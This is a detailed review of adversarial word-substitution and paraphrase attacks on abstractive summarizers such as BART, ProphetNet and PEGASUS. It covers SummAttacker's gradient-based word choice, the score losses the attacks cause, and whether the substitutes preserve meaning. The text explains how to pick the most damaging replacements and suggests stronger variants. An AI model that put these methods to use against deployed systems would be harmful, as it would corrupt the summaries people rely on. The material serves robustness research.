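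A small step in the direction opposite to $\mathbf{g}_{w_i}$ makes the reference summary less probable, and the rule picks the candidate whose change in embedding is closest to that direction. Chen and colleagues follow AdvGen in calling the function "cosine distance", but the formula should use cosine similarity, because a distance would be smallest for the best match. *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) restates AdvGen's rule with a plain cosine.

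As a two-dimensional example of the rule, suppose the original word lies at (1, 0) and the direction against the gradient is the unit vector (−0.6, 0.8). The language model has produced three candidates, A, B and C.

| Candidate | Embedding | Change from original | Length of change | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.7, 0.6) | (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| B | (1.4, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.41 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
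| C | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−1.5, 1.0) | 1.80 | 1.70 | 0.94 |

For A, the dot product is (−0.3)(−0.6) + (0.6)(0.8) = 0.66, and dividing by the length of 0.67 gives a cosine of 0.98. This is the highest cosine, so SummAttacker picks A. By this estimate, B would make the reference summary slightly more probable. HotFlip's first-order rule, which ranks candidates by the dot product, would pick C.

The two rules differ only in how they treat the length of the step. The dot product estimates the total rise in loss. The cosine divides that estimate by the lengths of the step and the gradient. The gradient's length is the same for every candidate, so the cosine ranks candidates by the estimated rise per unit of step length.

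This helps because the estimate is reliable only for small jumps. C's predicted rise of 1.70 relies on the slope staying the same over a jump 2.7 times as long as A's. The dot product also favors words just for being distant, and distant words are more likely to be unrelated to the original. The candidate list already excludes most words that don't fit the sentence, though, so this second benefit is smaller than it would be in a search of the whole vocabulary.

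Because the cosine ignores the size of the change, the attack can choose a harmless word. Suppose there is a candidate D at (0.94, 0.08). Its change of (−0.06, 0.08) points exactly against the gradient, so its cosine is 1 and it beats A. But its predicted rise in loss is only 0.10, less than a sixth of A's. D could be another form of the same word, such as a plural, which the summarizer treats almost identically. The cosine doesn't favor nearby words, though. C would beat A at any distance if C's direction were slightly better.

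The choice is less clear-cut with real embeddings than in the example. BART-large uses 1,024 dimensions, and in a space that large two random directions are nearly perpendicular. If the ten candidates lay in random directions from the original word, the best of them would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with the gradient. The candidates are not random, but most of the movement from the original word to the winning one is still likely to be perpendicular to the gradient, which gives no information about those directions. The formula also assumes that every word has a single embedding, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they compare words of several tokens.

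The rule therefore guarantees that the chosen word lies in the most promising direction of the ten, but not that it will make the summary worse. The attacker could instead run the summarizer on all ten versions of the sentence and keep the most damaging one. For a single replacement in a Gigaword sentence, this takes little computation. The gradient saves much more computation in AdvGen, which has to produce new examples throughout training, or in a search of a whole vocabulary. With a list this short, using the gradient mostly makes the attack weaker than it could be, so one substitution from these lists could cause larger losses than Chen and colleagues measured.

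### The number of candidates and the cost

A longer list provides more candidates for the gradient-based selection. Chen and colleagues varied $K$ up to about 14 on Gigaword, and every summarizer they tested scored lower as $K$ grew. They chose $K = 10$ because time and memory use also increase with $K$. AdvGen also used ten candidates.

Each additional candidate should help less. In the random-direction model, going from 10 candidates to 50 raises the best cosine only from about 0.05 to 0.07. The language model also assigns the added words lower probability, so they fit the sentence less well. Li and colleagues also found that a longer list made their attack succeed more often, while the similarity between original and altered texts fell by less than 2%. They take this as evidence that all the candidates are reasonable, but the similarity score came from embeddings of the text, and changing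 a few words in a 215-word review may barely affect it.

Li and colleagues tested a probability threshold that removed unlikely candidates from the list, and it had little effect. With the threshold, the attack on a film-review classifier needed 440 queries instead of 454, and accuracy after the attack was 12.4% instead of 11.4%. They concluded that some low-scoring candidates may not be meaningful, so the attack can skip them with little loss of effectiveness.

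SummAttacker needs little compute to replace a word that BART stores as one token. It uses the summarizer's attention weights, one gradient computation, one set of language-model predictions and at most ten cosines. Words of several tokens take more compute because the attack has to score every combination for perplexity, and the number of combinations grows tenfold with each extra token.

Chen and colleagues give no running time per document, but figures for related methods indicate the scale. AdvGen added at most 20% to ordinary training time. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per film review, against 42 for TextFooler and 2,582 for an older genetic-algorithm attack. BERT-Attack spent most of that time querying the classifier, and SummAttacker largely avoids such queries by using gradients. Chen and colleagues list the computing needed to build a perturbed training set as a limitation, and they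 warn about the Transformer's running time on collections of long texts such as patents.

### Access to the model and transfer to others

SummAttacker is a white-box attack, so it needs more access to the model than PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which use only the classifier's output scores. It also uses the reference summary $y$ to compute the gradient. Every document in a test set comes with a reference, but an attacker targeting a new article wouldn't have one. The attacker could instead use the summarizer's own output on the clean article, as in Seq2Sick.

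Chen and colleagues tested five summarizers on attacked inputs: the pretrained models BART and ProphetNet, two systems trained with methods meant to improve robustness (R3F and SSTIA), and their own DASum, which they trained to withstand such changes. They don't say whether they attacked each summarizer separately or made the examples once on BART and reused them. Some details suggest reuse: they present SummAttacker with BART as the model under attack, refer to a single attacked test set, and print the same altered sentences next to the outputs of both SSTIA and DASum. But they also describe the attack as finding words that are vulnerable "for the target model", which would fit separate attacks.

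The difference affects any comparison between the five. An example made on BART exploits BART's gradients, and another model may be insensitive to that word but just as vulnerable to a different one. BERT-Attack shows that the effect can be large, at least for classifiers. On film reviews, a direct attack cut the accuracy of BERT-large to 12.4%, but examples made on the smaller BERT-base left it at 86%. Transfer worked better on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy was 43% on the transferred examples and 13.2% under direct attack. If Chen and colleagues did reuse examples made on BART, their scores for the other four summarizers, including DASum, probably make those systems look more robust than a direct attack would.

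## How far substituted words lower the scores on Gigaword and CNN/DailyMail

SummAttacker lowered ROUGE-1 by 4 to 5 points when it changed one word in each Gigaword sentence, and by 7 to 8 points when it changed 5% of the tokens in each CNN/DailyMail article. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on four existing summarizers, including BART.

The second, ProphetNet, is a Transformer that Qi, Yan and colleagues pretrained to predict the next two tokens at every step instead of one (*ProphetNet*, 2020). R3F, from *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) by Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, is a method of fine-tuning BART. SSTIA, from *Target-Side Input Augmentation for Sequence to Sequence Generation* (2022) by Xie, Lv and colleagues, trains the decoder partly on "pseudo tokens", which are averages of word embeddings weighted by the probability the decoder assigns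 to each word.

The table gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on the attacked inputs.

| Model | Gigaword, one word changed | CNN/DailyMail, 5% of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 / 15.64 / 32.52 | 36.45 / 12.29 / 33.36 |
| ProphetNet | 35.56 / 15.87 / 32.79 | 36.98 / 12.68 / 33.80 |
| R3F | 35.69 / 16.29 / 32.91 | 37.28 / 12.98 / 34.83 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 / 16.90 / 33.25 | 37.49 / 13.05 / 35.15 |

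### The clean scores and the size of the loss

Chen and colleagues show the clean scores only in a bar chart of average ROUGE, without numbers. In the text, they state two of the baselines' losses: SSTIA lost 4.01 points of ROUGE-1 on Gigaword, and R3F lost 7.33 points of average ROUGE on CNN/DailyMail.

R3F's three attacked scores average 28.36, which together with the R3F figure implies a clean average of 35.69. Aghajanyan and colleagues report clean scores of 44.38, 21.53 and 41.17, which also average 35.69. A fresh training run would be unlikely to match to two decimals, so Chen and colleagues probably took the clean score from that paper or ran the same trained model.

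The next table therefore uses the clean scores that Aghajanyan and colleagues list for BART, ProphetNet and R3F. SSTIA's clean score is inferred from its stated loss. All the percentages, and all the losses except SSTIA's, are calculated here from published scores.

| Test set and model | Clean ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | ROUGE-1 loss | ROUGE-2 loss | ROUGE-L loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword, BART | 39.29 / 20.09 / 35.65 | 4.06 (10%) | 4.45 (22%) | 3.13 (9%) |
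| Gigaword, ProphetNet | 39.51 / 20.42 / 36.69 | 3.95 (10%) | 4.55 (22%) | 3.90 (11%) |
| Gigaword, R3F | 40.45 / 20.69 / 36.56 | 4.76 (12%) | 4.40 (21%) | 3.65 (10%) |
| Gigaword, SSTIA | 40.56 (implied) / – / – | 4.01 (10%) | – | – |
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | 44.16 / 21.28 / 40.90 | 7.71 (17%) | 8.99 (42%) | 7.54 (18%) |
| CNN/DailyMail, ProphetNet | 44.20 / 21.17 / 41.30 | 7.22 (16%) | 8.49 (40%) | 7.50 (18%) |
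| CNN/DailyMail, R3F | 44.38 / 21.53 / 41.17 | 7.10 (16%) | 8.55 (40%) | 6.34 (15%) |

R3F's stated loss of 7.33 points of average ROUGE is the mean of the three losses in the last row, and is about 21% of its average on clean input. The same calculation gives a loss of 8.08 points, or 23%, for BART.

These losses are reported to two decimals, but they are less certain than that. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained BART themselves. If they compared their own attacked scores with clean scores from other laboratories, the difference includes any shortfall in their training as well as the effect of the attack. The published BART score is at least reproducible, since *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) got 44.1, 21.2 and 41.0 on CNN/DailyMail with the released fine-tuned model. A training shortfall of a few tenths of a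 point would hardly matter, but one of 2 points would account for half of the Gigaword loss.

ProphetNet's losses also depend on which version is the baseline. Qi and colleagues pretrained one version on 16 GB of text and another on 160 GB. The 16 GB version had a ROUGE-1 of 43.68 on CNN/DailyMail and 39.55 on Gigaword. Measured from those scores, the losses would be 6.70 and 3.99 points instead of 7.22 and 3.95.

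BART loses more ROUGE-1 points under attack than it had gained from pretraining. Aghajanyan and colleagues also list a Transformer trained from scratch, which reaches a ROUGE-1 of 35.70 on clean Gigaword inputs and 38.27 on clean CNN/DailyMail articles. BART under attack scores lower than this Transformer on both test sets.

On CNN/DailyMail, all four attacked models also score below the method of copying an article's first three sentences, which gets 40.42, 17.62 and 36.67 on clean articles. This comparison is unfair to the models because copying from an attacked article would reproduce any substituted words in its opening, and Chen and colleagues don't report copying's scores on attacked articles.

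ROUGE-2 has the greatest relative loss, partly because a summary has fewer matching word pairs than matching words to begin with. If BART writes a summary of 53 words, the average length of a CNN/DailyMail reference, a ROUGE-1 of 44.16 means about 23 matching words and a ROUGE-2 of 21.28 means about 11 matching pairs. The attack removes roughly four of those words and five of those pairs.

### Did any of the training methods help?

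The four models differ in ways that might have protected some of them, but their losses are close together.

ProphetNet's pretraining included some wrong words, unlike BART's. Qi and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens for the model to recover and replaced a tenth of those with random tokens instead of a mask symbol, so about 1.5% of the pretraining text was wrong. Yet ProphetNet's score fell by only 0.11 points less than BART's on Gigaword and 0.49 less on CNN/DailyMail, and the CNN/DailyMail difference is no larger than the uncertainty about ProphetNet's clean score. This comparison is weak evidence about whether such pretraining helps, because the two models differ in other ways and random tokens are easier to recognize as errors than plausible substitutes.

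R3F might look like the best candidate, since Chen and colleagues call it a robust text generation method. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda \, KL_S\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(x+z)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output probabilities, $x$ is the vectors that represent the input, and $z$ is small random noise. $KL_S$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The model learns to give nearly the same output when its input vectors shift slightly.

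Aghajanyan and colleagues designed the penalty to stop fine-tuning from damaging what a model had learned in pretraining. Earlier methods searched for the most harmful shift, but R3F replaced that search with random noise to save computation. SummAttacker instead uses the gradient to choose a direction and jumps to another word's embedding. Under attack, R3F lost slightly less ROUGE-1 than BART on CNN/DailyMail (7.10 points against 7.71) but more on Gigaword (4.76 against 4.06). Its lead over BART on Gigaword fell from 1.16 points on clean inputs to 0.46 after the attack.

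SSTIA had the highest score under attack of the four on both test sets. On Gigaword, however, it also had the highest clean score, and its score fell by almost the same amount as BART's. A similar drop is expected from SSTIA's design, because Xie and colleagues vary the decoder's side of the training data, while the attack changes the encoder's input.

If Chen and colleagues reused attacked inputs made on BART, the losses of the other three models are probably too low.

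### BERTScore hardly changes

BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, falls much less than ROUGE. BART scored 87.23 on attacked CNN/DailyMail articles. Chen and colleagues don't report its score on clean articles, but *Differentiable N-gram Objective on Abstractive Summarization* (2022) gives 87.98 for BART-large, with the same ROUGE scores as in the table above. That is a drop of 0.75 points, or 0.9%, compared with 17% for ROUGE-1. The two papers may have calculated BERTScore with different settings, so 0.75 is a rough estimate.

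On the Gigaword test set, DASum had the smallest BERTScore loss, at 0.28 points, and each of the four baselines lost more.

A loss of 0.75 isn't negligible on this scale, because published scores for summarizers lie close together. In the *Differentiable N-gram Objective* paper, the smaller BART-base gets 88.23, a quarter of a point above BART-large, although its ROUGE-1 is 0.9 lower. PEGASUS gets 88.27 in *Towards Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), an earlier paper by the same first author as the SummAttacker study. The attack lowered BART's score by about three times the gap between these models on clean text. *Improving Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization by Controlling Confounding Effect of Irrelevant Sentences* (2022), which tested summaries of answers from question-and-answer forums, found that every model scored above 95 and described the metric as saturated.

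Scores bunch together in this way because BERTScore gives partial credit for almost any word. Common words have close matches in nearly any summary, and a wrong content word still gets credit for being somewhat similar to the right one. A loss expressed as a percentage of the raw score therefore looks too small. If an unrelated summary scored 80, BART's clean score would be only 8 points above that floor, and a loss of 0.75 would be about 9% of the usable range. That is still much smaller than the relative loss in ROUGE-1, partly because ROUGE gives no credit when a summary uses a near-synonym of the reference's word.

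### Are short documents more vulnerable?

Chen and colleagues conclude that summarizers of short documents are more vulnerable than summarizers of long ones. They suggest that a model depends more on each word when the input is short, but can find the same information elsewhere in a long article.

Contrary to the claim, every model with known clean scores had a larger raw loss on CNN/DailyMail. But SummAttacker changed many more words there, about 35 in a 700-word article. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what the loss is divided by. The table shows the calculation for BART's ROUGE-1.

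| | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 4.06 | 7.71 |
| Words changed | 1 | about 35 |
| Points lost per changed word | 4.06 | 0.22 |
| Share of the input changed | 3.3% | 5% |
| Points lost per 1% of the input changed | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Per changed word, the loss on Gigaword is about 18 times as large as on CNN/DailyMail, which supports the claim. Per 1% of the input changed, the loss on Gigaword is slightly smaller. If one word were 1% of a Gigaword input, as Chen and colleagues state, the loss per 1% would be 4.1 points, which is larger than on CNN/DailyMail.

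The relative losses are even more regular. For each 1% of the input changed, BART lost 3.1% of its clean ROUGE-1 on Gigaword and 3.5% on CNN/DailyMail. The figures for ProphetNet are 3.0% and 3.3%, and for R3F 3.5% and 3.2%. The damage is therefore roughly proportional to the share of the text that the attacker changes, though two test sets are too few to establish a general rule.

Much of the 18-fold difference per word also comes from the length of the summaries. One matching word adds about 11 points of ROUGE-1 in a Gigaword headline but less than 2 in a 53-word CNN/DailyMail summary. If the summaries were as long as their references, BART lost about 0.36 of a matching word per substitution on Gigaword and 0.12 on CNN/DailyMail. This threefold difference is a more plausible measure of how much each input word matters.

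Even the threefold figure depends on an average that may be misleading. Dividing by 35 treats every substitution as equally harmful, but the attack presumably starts with the words that get the most attention, and the last few substitutions may have little effect. The first substitution in a long article could lower the score by far more than 0.22 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test one changed word on CNN/DailyMail or several on Gigaword, so their data can't separate the effect of document length from that of the number of changes.

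The two test sets also differ in their summaries, which are headlines in Gigaword and several sentences of highlights in CNN/DailyMail. A separately fine-tuned model handles each set. Some of the changed words may not have reached the model. Qi and colleagues pretrained ProphetNet on inputs of 512 tokens, for example, and if Chen and colleagues kept that limit, the end of a 700-word article was cut off. A cleaner test of the effect of length would shorten the same articles to several lengths, keep the reference summary fixed and change one word in each version.

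### The claim that word substitution hardly matters

By contrast, Li and Liu (2023) write in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)* that word substitution rarely influences summarization, because advanced abstractive models use information from whole sentences. They give no measurements for this claim, and the results table in their two-page paper has no row for word substitution.

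The losses under SummAttacker contradict the claim as a general statement, though a weaker version may still be true. One substitution in a long article lowers scores only slightly on average, and replacing a random word might lower them less than replacing one chosen by attention and gradient. Chen and colleagues didn't measure random substitutions, so the effect of ordinary variation in word choice is unknown.

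Li and Liu attack whole sentences instead. Their target is PEGASUS, and their articles come from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries. The attack first deletes each sentence of an article in turn, runs the summarizer on what is left and records how much ROUGE falls:

$$G_i = R_0 - R_i$$

where $R_0$ is the score for the full article and $R_i$ the score without sentence $i$. If the full article scores 45 and the version without its fourth sentence scores 30, that sentence has an importance of 15. A paraphrasing model then rewrites the most important sentences, up to 20% of the article and never more than five. The algorithm calculates the 20% from the average article length, so a short article can have a larger share rewritten.

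For comparison, Li and Liu also deleted the selected sentences or translated them into German and back. They repeated each attack using two older methods of ranking sentences, tf-idf (which favors words that are frequent in one document and rare in others) and TextRank (which favors sentences similar to many others). The table shows the fall in ROUGE F1.

| Change to the sentences | Ranked by tf-idf | Ranked by TextRank | Ranked by PEGASUS |
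|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 10.3 | 11.3 | 14.3 |
| Deletion | 13.2 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Paraphrase | 13.3 | 12.0 | 18.4 |

Using PEGASUS itself to rank the sentences made every attack stronger, by 3 to 6 points. More surprisingly, paraphrasing a sentence did about as much harm as deleting it, whichever ranking Li and Liu used. Either PEGASUS couldn't use the content of a reworded sentence, or the paraphrasing model had lost that content. The second explanation is a serious possibility because the similarity between original and paraphrased sentences, calculated from word vectors, was only 72.8 on a scale where 100 presumably means identical. Back-translation kept the similarity at 75.8 and did less damage.

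The size of the losses is also doubtful because Li and Liu drew their 1,000 articles from XSum's training split. If the PEGASUS model they attacked had been fine-tuned on XSum, as its use on this dataset suggests, its training data included these articles and their reference summaries. The model could then reproduce some memorized references, which would raise the clean score, and changing the articles could prevent it from doing so. The loss on articles outside the training data might be considerably smaller than 18.4 points.

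The reported loss of 18.4 points is more than twice BART's loss under SummAttacker on CNN/DailyMail, but the paraphrase attack may also alter about four times as much of the text. Li and Liu do not give a score on unaltered articles or say which variant of ROUGE they used. The loss would be about 41% of the ROUGE-1 score of 45.3 that BART gets on XSum in the *Tradeoff* paper. That would be roughly 2% of the score for each 1% of the article rewritten, compared with 3.5% for SummAttacker's substitutions on CNN/DailyMail.

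## Whether the substitutes keep the meaning and a lower score means a worse summary

A fall in ROUGE is evidence of fragility only if the altered document means the same as the original, so that the old reference summary is still a fair target. The lower score must also reflect a worse summary and not just different wording. Chen and colleagues had people rate a sample of SummAttacker's altered documents, but they report no human ratings of the summaries.

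### What the raters judged

Three PhD students rated 100 randomly chosen samples of original and altered text for semantic and grammatical correctness on a scale of 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues also measured how similar the original and altered documents were. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a text into a single vector, and took the cosine between the two documents' vectors.

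| Test set | Version | Semantic score | Grammar score | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | original | 4.4 | 4.7 | – |
| Gigaword | altered | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.96 |
| CNN/DailyMail | original | 4.4 | 4.6 | – |
| CNN/DailyMail | altered | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.94 |

The kappa statistic, which measures how much raters agree beyond chance, was 0.54 for the semantic scores and 0.48 for grammar. If raters would agree on 40% of the texts by chance, a kappa of 0.54 means they agreed on about 72%. Chen and colleagues call the agreement moderate and the altered texts' scores reasonably close to the originals'.

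The semantic score probably doesn't measure whether the meaning survived, though. The originals scored 4.4, and a text compared with itself should score 5, so the raters seem to have judged whether each text made sense on its own, which a sentence can do even if it reports something different from the original.

The average ROUGE score also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A drop of 0.3 could mean that the summary of every Gigaword sentence scored slightly lower, or that one in ten lost three points and the rest lost nothing. The second case would matter much more, because the sentences whose meaning changed could also be the ones with the largest losses.

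In their study of translation models, Michel and colleagues asked raters a more useful question. They showed raters two sentences together and asked how similar the meanings were, from 0 to 5. A 2 meant that some key information was different, a 3 that only the details differed, and a 4 that the meaning was essentially equal but some expressions were unnatural. On that scale, an original paired with itself gets a 5 unless it was badly written, and a fluent sentence with a changed fact gets a low score.

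### Why one changed word hardly affects the similarity score

The similarity scores of 0.96 and 0.94 compare the two versions, but one word has little effect on a vector that represents a whole document. Suppose an encoder averaged its word vectors, and the vectors of different words were equally long and perpendicular. Replacing one word in 30 with an unrelated word would then give a cosine similarity of 29/30, or about 0.97, and replacing 5% of the words would give 0.95.

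Chen and colleagues report almost exactly these scores. Scores this high would be unremarkable even if SummAttacker's substitutes were unrelated to the original words. The match doesn't show that they were unrelated, because the Universal Sentence Encoder is more sophisticated than a plain average.

Chiang and Lee tested the same encoder on news stories that TextFooler had attacked. They replaced between one and ten of the words TextFooler had changed, using one type of substitute at a time, and compared a 15-word window around the latest change with the same window in the original. Even when the substitutes were random common words, the average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, while attacks often set their minimum similarity at 0.85 or lower. Antonyms lowered the score by about as much as synonyms did. The scores were higher still when they compared whole sentences instead of windows,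 much as SummAttacker's evaluation compares whole documents.

Two newer general-purpose encoders gave similar results. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because most encoders are not trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. Two models fine-tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity were better at separating antonyms from synonyms.

Comparing the original word directly with its substitute would catch more of the bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee tested how well a similarity threshold on TextFooler's adjusted embeddings separated true synonyms from other words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms and at least 0.90 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms for a different sense of the word.

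### What published attacks actually insert

The candidate lists that attacks choose from contain few dictionary synonyms, but an attack could still pick those few. Chiang and Lee therefore also ran their WordNet check on the words that three attacks actually inserted into news stories to fool a BERT-based topic classifier. One of the attacks, BAE, takes its substitutes from BERT, so it is the closest of the three to SummAttacker.

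| Attack | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Other form of the word | Antonym | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 16.2% | 73.2% | 3.9% | 0% | 6.7% |
| TextFooler | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% | 89.4% |

The PWWS figures are slightly lower than the 20% and 75% in the paper's main text because the table takes them from the appendix, where the categories add up to all 26,600 replacements.

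The attacks' filters evidently let through substitutions that change the meaning, and some of the printed examples would change any accurate summary. PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who analyzed a poisoned politician's blood, and TextFooler changed the location of a story about arthritis patients from Singapore to Malaysia. SummAttacker doesn't replace place names, so it would keep "Singapore", but it has no rule against swaps like "lineage" for "blood".

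The last column must include some acceptable paraphrases. Human ratings avoid this problem, and a 2024 competition on attacking misinformation classifiers collected them. One entry was an extended version of BeamAttack, a word-replacement attack described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). Raters judged that 7% of its altered texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. All the rated texts came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks. For that dataset and classifier, the attack's outputs had an average semantic similarity of 0.84 on an automatic measure.

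*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports a similar result for another entry, in which 11% of texts kept their meaning. When the team examined some of its own examples, about half contained false information that wasn't in the original. In one, "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid".

These rates are probably worse than SummAttacker's, because both attacks search for any change that alters a classifier's decision, and BeamAttack can also delete words. Fazla and colleagues suspect that these deletions caused much of the nonsense. But they attribute the changed meanings partly to taking replacements from a language model, which SummAttacker also does.

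More recently, *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for producing altered versions of texts, used a language model as the judge. Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs directly, with three verdicts per pair. The paper also reports edit distance, the amount of text that changed, because a verdict of "same meaning" shows little if the two texts are nearly identical. The same caution applies to a similarity of 0.96 after a single substitution. The model is also an imperfect judge, since it gave low ratings to texts with altered characters whose meaning, the paper maintains, a reader would still recover.

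### Barrister, party and bonfire

Chen and colleagues print three substitutions that show the problem more clearly than the averages. Each raises the question of what a faithful summary of the altered sentence would contain.

The mildest substitution replaces "attorney" with "barrister" in a sentence reporting that Zacarias Moussaoui was removed from court after repeatedly rejecting his court-appointed defense attorney. The two words are close in everyday use, although a barrister is a kind of lawyer that American courts don't have. A faithful summary could use "barrister", "lawyer" or "attorney", and the rest should stay the same. BART generated a summary in which Moussaoui had been removed "after rejecting defense barris". The event is correct, but the word is unfinished. A reader could probably guess the word, but no change in the input's meaning explains why it was cut off.

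"Government" and "party" are not synonyms. Replacing "government" with "party" in a sentence where Obama asks voters to support his government's economic policies puts more weight on the coming election. But the policies are mostly the same, and BART's original summary, that voters should back "his economic policies", is still true of the altered sentence. A summary that mentioned his party or the Democrats would also be fine. "Gop economic policies" is wrong because it attributes the president's policies to his opponents.

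The third substitution, "bonfire" for "wildfire", changes what happened. A wildfire burns out of control, while a bonfire is a fire that people light on purpose. On the scale used by Michel and colleagues, the pair would probably get a 2, for different key information. The altered sentence says that winds pushed a bonfire toward the ski area of the Sun Valley resort while officials ordered hundreds more homes evacuated. SSTIA summarized it as "hundreds more homes evacuated as winds push bonfire closer to california ski resort".

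"Bonfire" is correct here because the word appears in the input. "California" is made up, since no state appears in the input and the fire is in Idaho in the reference.

DASum, the model that Chen and colleagues trained to resist such changes, wrote "winds push wildfire closer to sun valley ski area" for both versions. They present this as a success, and it is one if the goal is to recover what the reporter originally wrote. A human editor might make the same correction, because bonfires rarely force hundreds of evacuations. But the summary is unfaithful to the altered document that the model received. A model that always restored the expected word would also get a story wrong when the unexpected word was true.

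### What a correct copy costs in ROUGE

The reference for the fire story is "gusty winds whip idaho wildfire near sun valley ski area; hundreds more homes evacuated", which has 14 words. DASum's nine-word summary matches six of them (winds, wildfire, sun, valley, ski and area). If it had copied "bonfire" from its input, it would match five:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 6}{14 + 9} = 0.522 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 5}{14 + 9} = 0.435$$

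ROUGE-1 would fall from 52.2 to 43.5. The summary faithful to the altered input gets the lower score. The loss of 8.7 points is about twice the average loss SummAttacker caused on Gigaword.

SSTIA's summary of the altered story contains one correct word that isn't in the reference and one false word, so we can compare how much each lowers the score.

| Version of SSTIA's summary | Words | Matches | ROUGE-1 |
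|---|---|---|---|
| As written, with "bonfire" and "california" | 13 | 6 | 44.4 |
| "Bonfire" changed to "wildfire" | 13 | 7 | 51.9 |
| "California" deleted | 12 | 6 | 46.2 |

The faithful word "bonfire" lowers the ROUGE score by 7.4 points, and the invented location "california" lowers it by 1.7. ROUGE doesn't compare the summary with the input, so it can't distinguish a copied substitute from a made-up word. "Bonfire" lowers the score more only because it replaced a word that was in the reference, while "california" replaced nothing and just made the summary longer.

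In a headline of typical length, one lost match lowers the score by about 11 points. Correct copying would therefore be enough to explain BART's average loss of roughly 4 points on Gigaword if, in about 36% of the headlines, the model copied a substitute where the reference had the original word. That rate is conceivable, because SummAttacker picks the word that gets the most attention, which is more likely than most to appear in the summary. But the attack doesn't change names, and many of the matching words in a headline are names. Real errors like "gop" also account for part of the loss.

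Most of this question could be settled by having the scorer accept the substitute as a match wherever the reference contains the original word. Any remaining drop in score would come from something other than copying the substitute. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test. They do report QuestEval, which checks a summary against its source document instead of a reference, but they don't specify whether that source was the original document or the altered one. If it was the original, a copied substitute such as "bonfire" would count as an error.

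### The criterion of Michel and colleagues

Michel and colleagues proposed a way to weigh the damage to the output against the damage to the input. An attack on a translation model, they argue, should preserve meaning on the source side and destroy it on the target side. Let $y$ be the reference translation, $y_M$ the model's translation of the original sentence $x$, and $\hat{y}_M$ its translation of the altered sentence $\hat{x}$. With a similarity score $s_{\text{tgt}}$ between 0 and 1, the relative loss of quality is

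$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M) - s_{\text{tgt}}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s_{\text{tgt}}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

and the attack succeeds if

$$s_{\text{src}}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}} > 1$$

where $s_{\text{src}}$ is the similarity between the original and altered inputs. Moving $s_{\text{src}}$ to the other side gives $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, so the output must lose a larger share of its quality than the input lost of its meaning. If the input keeps 0.85 of its meaning and the translation loses 0.25 of its quality, the sum is 1.10 and the attack counts. If the input keeps only 0.70, the same loss gives 0.95, and the model may just have translated a different sentence.

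They measured both similarities with chrF, which measures the overlap of short character sequences. They replaced three words per sentence under different restrictions. The table shows the results for a word-based Transformer translating French into English, scaled so that the threshold is 100.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Relative loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 73.2 | 24.7 | 97.9 |
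| One of the 10 nearest words in embedding space | 77.9 | 18.6 | 96.5 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 87.0 | 21.8 | 108.8 |

Unrestricted replacement did the most damage to the translations, but it damaged the source even more. Michel and colleagues compared the attacks in 12 settings, covering three source languages, two architectures and two ways of splitting words. By their figures, letter swaps on average damaged the translation more than the source in all 12 settings, unrestricted replacement did so in one, and nearest-neighbor replacement in none. They conclude that attacks without constraints don't preserve meaning in general.

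The low sums for nearest neighbors partly reflect the choice of metric. A scrambled word keeps its letters, while a perfect synonym may share none with the original, so chrF rates the scrambled word as closer. When they measured the Czech and German sources with METEOR, which recognizes synonyms in some languages, the nearest neighbors did better than the scrambled words. They preferred chrF because it agreed best with human ratings. On 900 French sentence pairs, its correlation with those ratings was still loose at 0.59, but higher than the 0.44 for METEOR and 0.42 for BLEU, a common translation metric.

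SummAttacker passes this test, at least nominally. SSTIA's relative ROUGE-1 loss on Gigaword was 0.10, and adding the source similarity of 0.96 gives 1.06.

This is weak evidence that the attack is valid. The margin is small, and any measure that put the source similarity below 0.90 would reverse the conclusion. The score of 0.96 comes from an encoder whose output barely changes when a word is replaced, and the loss comes from ROUGE, which can drop 11 points when a word changes, so the sum combines two very different scales.

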